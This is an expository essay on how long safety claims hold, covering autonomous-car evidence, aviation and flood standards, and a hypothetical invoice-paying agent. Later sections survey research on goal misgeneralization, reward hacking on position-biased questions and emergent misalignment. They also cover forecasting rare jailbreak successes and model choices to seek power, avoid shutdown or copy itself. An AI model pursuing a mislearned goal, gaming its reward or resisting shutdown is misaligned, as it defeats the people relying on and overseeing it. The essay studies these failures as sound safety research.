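The period people need a safety claim to cover can differ from the period the evidence can support. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from the evidence. It fixes an acceptable chance of an accident and calculates how much further a system can operate before it reaches that chance, which it calls the confidence horizon. Its example is a 90% chance that a fleet of autonomous cars will have no accident caused by its self-driving functions during the next year. A regulator can use such a claim to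 decide whether to allow another year of driving, even though nobody can yet show that the cars meet the much stricter standard they must meet in the long run.

Safe operation lengthens the confidence horizon, as a similar calculation shows. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the invoice agent has no fault that could make it leak account numbers. If it does have one, they don't know how often it would cause leaks, so they assume the constant rate that makes a leak in the coming period most likely. Before anyone uses the agent, the chance of a leak could be close to 10% even over a short period. After a year at 1,000 firms without a leak, the chance of one in another such year is at most about 2.6%. The chance is lower because a fault that caused frequent leaks would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes very rare leaks is unlikely to cause one soon.

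With a limit of 5%, the year of safe operation supports about three more years at 1,000 firms. If the company expands to 3,000 firms, it accumulates the same exposure in one year. Bishop and colleagues point out that the faster a fleet of cars grows, the sooner in calendar time it reaches its confidence horizon. The company can compare this horizon with the period for which customers will rely on the agent. If customers need five years and the evidence supports only three, the company can limit the number of firms, offer shorter contracts that customers can leave in practice, or collect more evidence first.

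### Many short claims

A short horizon has a drawback that is easy to miss. Suppose the company issues a new release every three months, and each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure before the next replaces it. At a threshold of 5%, the company can truthfully describe a serious failure as unlikely every time. Over five years it issues 20 releases, and if their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

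1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A customer with a five-year contract has an 18% chance of a serious failure, although nobody told her anything false. This is an objection to a horizon that ends at the next release, but not to one that lasts as long as she relies on the system, because that covers the whole series of releases. If she needs the total risk to stay below 5%, each release can have only about a 0.26% chance of a serious failure. Somebody has to track the total, and the team responsible for one release has little reason to do so.

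The 18% figure depends on the releases failing independently. The 1% might instead reflect doubt about a single fault that every release shares. In that case either all the releases have the fault or none does, and if the fault would already have made the first release fail, the total risk is still 1%. If each release introduces its own new faults, the risks accumulate. Most releases keep some of the old system and change the rest, so the total risk is usually between 1% and 18%.

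Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence survives such a change. An assessor starts out 90% sure that a type of autonomous car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. On cautious assumptions about everything else, 69 million miles without a fatality then give her 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The developer then updates the software. How far the updated car has to drive, again without a fatality, depends on how sure she is that the update made it no worse:

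| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old version did, even though the old car's record should count for something. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief in the old car's design but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse. Her method guards against the worst case that fits these beliefs, in which the old car was excellent and the update spoiled it.

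Past a certain point, a better record for the old car increases the number of miles that the new one needs. A nearly perfect record suggests that the old car was nearly perfect, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about the update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that carries forward both earlier safe driving and prior confidence that the software has no faults. This helps when there is little data from after the change.

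Frequent releases can therefore require more new evidence than they seem to. A developer may reasonably be certain that changing one line of text on a menu has made nothing worse, but can rarely be that sure after retraining the network. Under the FAA's guidance, the amount of new work also depends on the change. The maker of a modified airplane always assesses how the change affects the safety assessment, but may then need only a short statement that the old assessment still applies, or as much as a new plan for showing that the airplane is safe.

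### No limit

If the period had no end, "likely" would include every possible scenario with a constant rate above zero, however small. This would avoid the difficulties above, which all come from ending the period somewhere, and nobody could make the claim look good by choosing a short period. But as the period grows, λE increases without limit and the chance of meeting the scenario approaches 100%, whether it is a forged invoice, a mistaken grant of authority or a memory fault that swaps two account numbers. A likely-scenario claim would therefore cover almost as much as the physical possibility test.

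But rates can change. Suppose the company improves its menu every year, so that the rate of mistaken grants across all its customers is 0.1 in the first year, 0.05 in the second, 0.025 in the third, and so on. The rates for all future years add up to 0.2, so the chance that a mistaken grant ever happens is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, even though one remains possible every year.

For any sequence of yearly rates,

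P(ever) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)),

where each λ is the rate for the whole system in that year, with its exposure already counted. If the sum is finite, the chance stays below 100%. If the sum grows without limit, the scenario is bound to happen eventually. The formula takes the years to be independent.

A scenario can be certain to arise eventually even if its yearly rate falls towards zero. If the rate is 0.1 in the first year, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third and so on, the sum of the rates grows without limit, so the scenario is certain to arise at some point. But the chance that it has arisen passes 50% only after about 575 years, and 95% only after nearly six trillion. A scenario that is mathematically guaranteed to happen eventually can therefore still be very unlikely to happen during the life of any company.

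Customer growth can cancel an improvement in safety. If the company halves the accident rate per firm every year but doubles its number of customers, the total rate stays at 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one accident reaches 63% after ten years. Its engineers could still truthfully report that the agent becomes twice as safe each year.

If the total rate halves each year, the exact horizon matters little. The chance is 17.6% after five years, and extending the period forever adds less than one percentage point. The horizon matters most when the rate is steady or rising. Uncertainty about the rate can also keep the total chance below 100%. If there is a 90% chance that the agent lacks the fault that would make it leak account numbers, the chance that the fault ever causes a leak can't exceed 10%, however long the agent runs.

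An unlimited horizon makes sense for someone who wants an irreparable harm never to happen. Under the formula, she then has to keep reducing the rate fast enough for the sum to stay small, or stop using the system. A constant rate, however low, isn't good enough unless the exposure will end. If a company will retire an invoice agent in five years, a claim about the agent's own conduct over its service life covers as much as an unlimited claim would.

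### Aircraft and floods

Aviation regulators specify the time period that words such as "improbable" cover. The FAA defines four terms by how often engineers expect a failure during the life of one airplane or of all airplanes of a type, and gives each term a probability range per flight hour. The last two columns of the table below apply these ranges to a hypothetical type with 2,000 airplanes that each fly 50,000 hours, a total of 100 million hours.

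| FAA term | When engineers expect it | Average chance per flight hour | Expected number in one airplane's life | Expected number in the type's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | at least once in each airplane's life | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 0.5 to 50 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Remote | not in every airplane's life, but several times among a number of airplanes | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.005 to 0.5 | 10 to 1,000 |
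| Extremely remote | a few times in the life of the whole type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Extremely improbable | never in the life of the whole type | 10⁻⁹ or less | 0.00005 or less | 0.1 or less |

The more harm a failure would cause, the less often it is allowed to happen. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may be probable, while one that would kill several people must be extremely improbable. The worst failures are therefore judged over a long horizon, whereas they would be judged over a short one if the horizon were the time available for undoing harm.

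The limit of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the airplane's systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for those systems. Adding up every hazard on a real airplane proved impractical, so they assumed that a system failure could be catastrophic in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion hours.

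The limit therefore applies to one type of failure at a time. In the invented fleet, a failure exactly at the limit has a 9.5% chance of ever happening. If all 100 types of failure were at the limit, the engineers could expect about ten catastrophes in the fleet, even though they wouldn't expect any particular type to happen. The horizon also covers only one type of airplane, although the FAA's broader aim is that such failures should not happen on any airplane under the rule.

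In addition to the number, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can occur. A test could not establish such a low rate either, because an airplane would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without the failure to show a rate below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence.

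According to the 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators deal with software design faults by asking makers to show that they followed good development practice, and don't ask for a statistical argument. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme requirements. Developers of learned systems could easily borrow aviation's vocabulary, but they would also need a replacement for the accumulated knowledge of development practice behind it.

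Flood engineers start from a yearly probability. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a 100-year flood as one that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any year. Its return period, the average interval between such floods, is 100 years. The actual intervals vary widely, and one flood doesn't make the next any less likely. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between 10-year floods ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year record.

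In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the 1% flood, meaning a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. This was a compromise between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. A house in the area that this flood would cover has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The mortgage is a period of reliance, and it is long enough for an event that is rare in any single year to become fairly likely. A tenant who will leave after one year can reasonably use the 1% figure.

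An engineer can use the same arithmetic to turn a structure's intended life into a design standard. If she accepts a 10% chance that a flood will exceed the design level during a 50-year life, she needs to design for a return period of about 475 years. If she accepts only 5%, she needs about 975 years. She has to state the design life and the acceptable chance separately, so a critic can dispute either, whereas only calling a flood "unlikely" would leave both unstated.

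### When the system changes its surroundings

A return period is useful only while the river behaves as it did in the record. USGS's *100 year flood* explains that dams, diversions and new buildings can change how often a river reaches a given level. A dam can therefore change the frequency of the floods it was designed to withstand. Hydrologists have to re-estimate flood frequencies after such changes, and they also revise them as more data arrive, especially after a very large flood.

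An invoice agent can change its surroundings much faster. Besides the agent attracting more forgeries, suppliers stop including order numbers when they find that it can process invoices without them, so irregular invoices increase. Firms that have had no trouble for a year give it wider permissions. Clerks who no longer check payments forget what a suspicious one looks like. Aircraft engineers rarely face this problem. The FAA's guidance lists accepted probabilities for some weather conditions, such as 1 in 100 per flight hour for a kind of icing with very large drops, and an airplane's record of safe flights doesn't raise these figures. No regulator could publish a lasting figure of that kind for forged invoices.

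The formula for changing rates still applies if someone can forecast the rates. Suppose fraudsters discover a trick that empties an account at a rate of 1% in the first year, and the rate doubles every year because more firms use the agent and the reward grows. The rates for five years are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, which add up to 31% and give about a 27% chance of a discovery. Assuming that the first year's rate continues would give about 5%. If the rates also depend on chance events, such as whether a famous theft attracts imitators, the forecaster has to average over the possible outcomes of those events.

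The need to count exposure also carries over, as does the practice of setting a limit and asking for new evidence before extending it. But it is no longer safe to assume a constant rate by default. Paving over a river basin changes small floods more than large ones, because in a very large flood the soil is already saturated and absorbs little. Hydrologists therefore have some reason to think that building will affect the rarest floods least. We have no comparable reason to expect an agent's rarest scenarios to stay rare, since wider permissions can make one of them routine.

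A date alone is therefore a poor way to end a claim about such a system. The company could say that its claim lasts for one year or 1,000 firm-years, whichever comes first, and that it ends immediately if the company retrains the agent or widens its permissions, or if the share of forged invoices doubles. The last condition depends on somebody recognising forgeries that the agent may have missed, so it needs an independent check, such as a person investigating a sample of payments.

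Even this arrangement can fail if the agent changes how long people have to rely on it. In the first year, a firm can return to its old procedures within a week. By the fifth year, the clerks have left, the suppliers have adapted their invoices and the firm needs many months to replace the agent. A series of one-year claims, each well supported when the company made it, may then have led the firm to commit to the agent for much longer than a year. Before it gives up its ability to pay invoices without the agent, the firm needs a claim that covers the longer period.

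## Training data and the scenarios that alignment terms cover

The longer a firm relies on the invoice agent, the more situations the agent will meet that were not in its training data. Suppose that in every training example the agent had permission to pay approved invoices and nothing else. An agent that aims to pay what the firm has approved would have made the same payments, and earned the same reward, as an agent that aims to pay whatever it has permission to pay. The firm would find out which agent it had only after giving it access to the whole account.

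Training determines behaviour only in the situations it samples, so even a few features that never vary can leave behaviour undetermined in many others. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If none of the ten changes during training, the data contain one combination, and two aims that agree on it can differ on any of the other 1,023. A million more examples with the same ten values wouldn't distinguish the two aims.

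*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the condition formally. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. A lemma shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective on new distributions. This is only a possibility because the objective the agent learns also depends on which one the network and the training method make easier to learn.

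### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer, although its designer was. A mesa-optimizer is a system produced by training that is itself an optimizer. Its objective, which nobody wrote down, may differ from the training objective.

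Such a system is robustly aligned if its objective robustly agrees with the training objective "across distributions". It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly across "possible future data", whether in testing, deployment or further training. The training objective scores the system's behaviour, while the system's own objective scores the plans it is considering, so "agree" needs some interpretation. We can say they agree in a situation if the plan that the system's objective ranks highest also scores well on the training objective.

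Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, a robustly aligned agent goes to a blue door and a pseudo-aligned one goes to a red object.

The definition doesn't specify which distributions count. If it covers likely scenarios, it requires the system's objective to agree with the training objective in every situation that the system will probably meet within a stated period. If it covers relevant scenarios, it requires agreement in every situation that meets a stated test of relevance, however improbable.

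Suppose the agent learned "reach something red" and now steers a robot around a closed warehouse, where every door is red and nothing else is. Each year there is a 2% chance that the manager has the doors repainted. A scenario counts as "likely" if its chance is above 5%.

| Situations covered | Are repainted doors included? | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within one year | no, the chance is 2% | robustly aligned |
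| Likely within five years | yes, the chance is nearly 10% | pseudo-aligned |
| Within a design scope of "buildings with red doors" | no | robustly aligned |
| Could easily happen | yes, if the manager only has to order some paint | pseudo-aligned |
| Physically possible | yes | pseudo-aligned |

The agent's objective is the same in every row. The one-year verdict may be enough for a manager who will lease the robot for a year, but it would be odd to call an agent "robustly" aligned when a coat of paint can send it to the wrong place. The relevant-scenario version fits the word "robustly" better, as long as the speaker names the test.

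If "possible future data" means every physically possible input, robust alignment is about as demanding as full alignment, and probably no present system achieves it. The list of testing, deployment and further training suggests that the phrase means only data the system could realistically receive. Hubinger and colleagues could show that the danger exists without choosing between these readings, but anyone classifying an actual system has to choose.

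### A coin, a wall and some shields

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn reward, keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. If the agent instead acts incompetently in the new environment, that is a capability failure. For several years researchers could describe goal misgeneralization only in thought experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they call the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

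Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

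CoinRun's designers put the coin on the far right of every level, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, so a moved coin was not a likely scenario and lay outside the game's design scope. It is relevant to anyone who wants an agent that seeks coins, or who counts as relevant any level that a small change to the level generator could produce, but not to someone who only wants to win the game as designed. Langosco and colleagues chose this scenario because it separates two aims that training could not, so their result shows that the fault can arise but is little evidence of how often it would matter in use.

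Even a well-chosen scenario can hide the fault. A later test in *CoinRun* (2023) found that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that moved or jumped to the right at every step got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. A tester who tried only three levels would have had about a 21% chance of seeing the agent collect the coin in all three.

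The moved-coin test also left several explanations open. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the end wall, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of one network had learned different substitutes for the coin. This difference showed up only in a scenario even stranger than the moved coin, and other aims may still fit both tests.

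Shah and colleagues collected further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and stressed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the reward correctly. In one example, an agent collects apples in a grid while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy the monsters that attack it. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields nearly always useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters eventually ran out, but the agent kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples.

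Here the revealing scenario was a grid without monsters, and its probability depended on the time horizon. It was rare within 25 steps and close to inevitable within 200. If people will use the agent for 200 steps, the scenario is both likely and relevant. Nobody has to rearrange the game to produce it, because the agent brings it about by surviving.

### How rare a revealing situation can be

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels partly fixed the problem, making the agent much better at pursuing the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have since worked out why such a small share can be enough and when it isn't.

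Two training objectives differ in the scenarios they cover. The standard one maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of training situations. The other minimises regret, the gap between the reward the agent earns and the most that any agent could earn in the same situation. An adversary selects the situations with the largest regret, and training tries to make that regret small. Averaging weights each situation by how often it occurs in the mix, which corresponds to the weighted reading of "likely". The regret objective ignores probability and covers every situation the adversary can choose, which makes it a relevant-scenario standard.

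Suppose a simulated mouse can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99.5% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it meets later, and the mouse loses at least 0.8 in each of these, it will lose at least 0.72 on average. Under the regret objective, the adversary would pick a maze where the mouse loses at least 0.8, so training could not stop. A mouse that came within 0.01 of the best possible result on this objective would lose at most 0.01 on average under any mix of the mazes considered.

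Experiments in three small maze games agreed with the theory about averaging. In two games, the standard method produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of training mazes separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% for CoinRun, these figures suggest that no single share is safe for every task.

The regret methods usually coped with smaller shares, but they fell short of the guarantee. One of them did worse than standard training in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. It estimated the reward available in a maze from the agent's best result there, and the agent seldom did well by chance in the revealing mazes, where chests were scarce. When no training maze separated the goals, the adversary could find one that did only if it could edit mazes to create the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train in the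 revealing situations and reward the right behaviour there. A company could do this for an account handover by using a dummy account, but only after somebody had thought of the handover.

### The same faults in language models

The work on games used small networks, but researchers have since produced similar effects in language models, systems trained to continue text. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case similar to the coin agent. Models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and they learned to favour that position. Every training example was factually correct. An ordinary question whose correct answer is another option reveals the problem, and that scenario is likely on any reading of the term. The shift also appeared on kinds of question that weren't in the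 training data, and further training on unbiased questions reversed it unevenly.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure. They first trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions labelled A only. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the skill to answer the questions labelled B, but training had made it answer as Alice, who refuses them.

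The researchers invented the label B, so it has no natural probability. It represents any sign a model could use to distinguish the tasks it trains on from those it meets later. A second experiment used years as labels. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks marked 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 still didn't help with 2027. In actual use, the next year is certain to come. A developer who retrained such a model every January would always have a model that did well on the current year's tasks and badly on the next year's.

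Barzdukas and colleagues present all this as an existence proof and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. They put the damaging characters into the model before the reward training began, so the experiments don't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such characters. The experiments do show that success in training doesn't always carry over, even when the underlying task is the same.

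Training can also change behaviour in situations very different from those in the training data. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave on many other subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects this with goal misgeneralization.

### A learned reference class

One philosophical proposal treats these failures as cases of the reference class problem. On this view, a mesa-optimizer learns its own reference class, a way of dividing situations into those that are alike for the purposes of its objective and those that aren't. Its objective fits that class. Outside the class, the objective departs from the one training was meant to produce, in a structured way that can be predicted from the features the system treats as important.

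The proposal fits the red-door agent fairly well. An agent that sorts things by colour will go wrong when the colours change, but will cope with a new kind of door handle. The proposal also directs testers to features that were constant in training, which is more useful than telling them to "try unusual situations".

The proposal fits the coin agent less well. When the coin was moved, that agent still ran to the right as usual. The class of levels it had learned was broader than the class it had trained on, and included these new levels. The Alice model made the opposite mistake by separating questions that it should have treated alike. A learned class can thus be too broad or too narrow, and the proposal would have to cover both cases. There also isn't always a single class to find, since the two parts of the coin agent's network had learned different substitutes.

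A trained network's situation also differs from the problem that Venn and Reichenbach described, in which somebody has to choose a class, because the network already responds in a particular way. The developer does have to choose a class when she decides whether good results in the training levels are evidence about the new ones, so the proposal is more convincing about her position than about the network's.

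Its claim that the failures are structured has some experimental support. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one target and others with two targets in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had not determined these choices, but they were largely consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and in 89.73% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

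Agents also kept some attraction to the features of their first target after training on a second, and reversing the order of the targets could change their choices considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects that predicts an agent's preferences from its training, even for types of training they had not used to fit the model.

The researchers made these predictions knowing every feature that could matter and having many similar agents to learn from, so the lessons may not carry over to other settings. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour. A developer who had only one of these results would have predicted the other wrongly. The developer of an invoice agent also lacks a list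 of the features to compare.

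## Predicting deployment behaviour from tests

Without such a list, a developer can still test the agent and count its failures. Suppose she gives it 3,000 test invoices and it pays every one correctly. An agent that makes 1 wrong payment in 12,500 would pass this test about 79% of the time, so the result doesn't show that her agent never fails.

### What a clean test shows

Let p be the chance of a wrong payment on each invoice. If the invoices are independent, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

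n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. For 3,000 invoices, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, the "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability, so someone who had good reason to expect a bad agent may still expect one after a test with no failures.

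The rule also assumes that a trial has the same chance of failure as an occasion of use, which requires testers to draw trials at random from the mix of scenarios that users will produce. Suppose the developer draws 30,000 invoices from the current customers' mix and finds no wrong payments, which gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for that mix. The sample contains only about three forged invoices, and three successes leave a failure rate of up to 63% plausible for forgeries. (The approximation 3/n breaks down for such small samples, so I solved (1 − p)³ = 0.05 directly.) If 5% of a new customer's invoices are forged, wrong payments on forgeries alone could reach 3% of that customer's invoices.

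The developer could instead test forgeries separately. To support the claim that the agent pays fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, she needs about 3,000 independent trials in which it pays none. If she produces 3,000 forgeries by changing the names and sums on 30 templates, and the agent treats all copies of a template alike, she has only 30 independent trials. Even if the agent pays none of those forgeries, she can only support the claim that it pays fewer than about 10%. Her forgeries must also resemble the ones fraudsters will send, and fraudsters choose theirs after learning what works.

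### Adding what engineers already believe

The RAND Corporation's figure of 275 million fatality-free miles for autonomous cars follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The rule doesn't take into account anything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. For example, they may have verified a simple emergency-stop system that doesn't depend on machine learning.

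Bayesian inference can include prior knowledge. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when failures are very rare the answer depends heavily on the ones that were made up. The method of Zhao and colleagues requires much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, such as a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and a lower limit on any car's failure rate. The method then searches all the sets of starting probabilities that fit these beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

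When there have been no fatalities, the worst case is simple. It gives probability θ to a car that only just meets the goal and 1 − θ to a car that is only just worse than the required rate, p. After n fatality-free miles, the odds in favour of the good car are approximately

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n).

For 95% confidence these odds must reach 19 to 1, which gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

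If p is human drivers' fatality rate, an assessor who is initially 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs the 69 million miles mentioned earlier. One who is initially only 10% sure needs 476 million, considerably more than the rule of three requires, because she began by thinking the car was probably too dangerous.

A developer who wants to use the smaller number has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from historical records of systems that engineers verified in a similar way, and finding what fraction turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Such records may exist for an emergency stop, or for an invoice agent's rule that holds large payments, but large trained networks are too new to have long ones.

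A strong starting belief in the cars' safety also stops helping after many failures. Suppose the cars have 43 fatalities and the company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that they are 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles. The assessor who was 90% sure that the cars met the engineering goal needs about 79 billion, because cars that safe would have to drive an enormous distance before 43 deaths would be expected. These starting beliefs also never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive without a fatality.

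The same paper treats a move to another city much like a software update. The assessor states how sure she is that the car will be no more dangerous there, and if she has any doubt, the car must drive more miles, as after an update. The method can thus be used to work out how many extra miles a change in the mix of scenarios requires, but only somebody who knows both cities can judge how much doubt is reasonable.

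### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Language models pose the problem on a larger scale, because developers usually test them on hundreds or thousands of queries and users then send billions a day. A behaviour that never appeared in the test may appear many times in the first hour of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such behaviour.

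The method uses the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request may comply once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. A tester learns much more from each query by estimating this probability than by recording only "refused", because the estimate shows which queries came close to producing the behaviour.

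Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows. The researchers therefore look at the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds. The threshold for the top 1% indicates what to expect from the worst of 100 queries, and the threshold for the top 0.01% indicates what to expect from the worst of 10,000.

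To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. In the pattern that the researchers expect here, the score of the top 1 in n queries rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

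−ln p = A / n^d,

where A and d are constants that come from the fit.

For an invented example, suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another third:

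| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

One can also use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries will produce the behaviour when each is answered once. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce the behaviour.

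Jones and colleagues tried this on two kinds of behaviour. For the first, a language model simulated users trying to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, writing 100,000 queries for each. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less work than generating and checking many answers. For the second, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

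The results for dangerous substances were better than those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
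| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large misses mostly concern tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. A developer who wants to know whether any query will succeed half the time can ignore these errors, but they matter to one who expects a billion queries, where even a one-in-a-million probability is important. The method underestimated the danger of the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

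Forecasts for the multiple-choice questions were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad option more likely than not. Those are the questions where a developer needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices on multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in freer settings. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, they sampled whole answers about dangerous substances from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

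All these forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. The researchers couldn't check forecasts for billions of queries, because they would have had to generate that many. They expect the line to continue that far, and it may, but ten points from one test are weak evidence that it will.

### When the queries change

The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries and left changes in the kind of query to later work. They hope that past queries often represent future ones, so that a developer can build a test from earlier use or a small public trial. But they note that adversaries adapt to a model, and that users give it new tasks as it becomes more capable.

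Suppose somebody posts a query online that gets a harmful answer one time in ten, and copies of it come to make up 1 in 1,000 queries. A million queries would then include about 1,000 copies, which would produce about 100 harmful answers. The forecast in the invented example gave the worst query in a million a 1 in 15 chance of a harmful answer, so sending that query once would most likely produce none. The line may still be accurate for the old kinds of query.

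Developers can reduce the problem by applying the method while the model is in use, as the paper suggests, and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This works if the highest elicitation probabilities rise gradually before anything goes wrong, but it gives no warning of a query that succeeds the first time anyone tries it.

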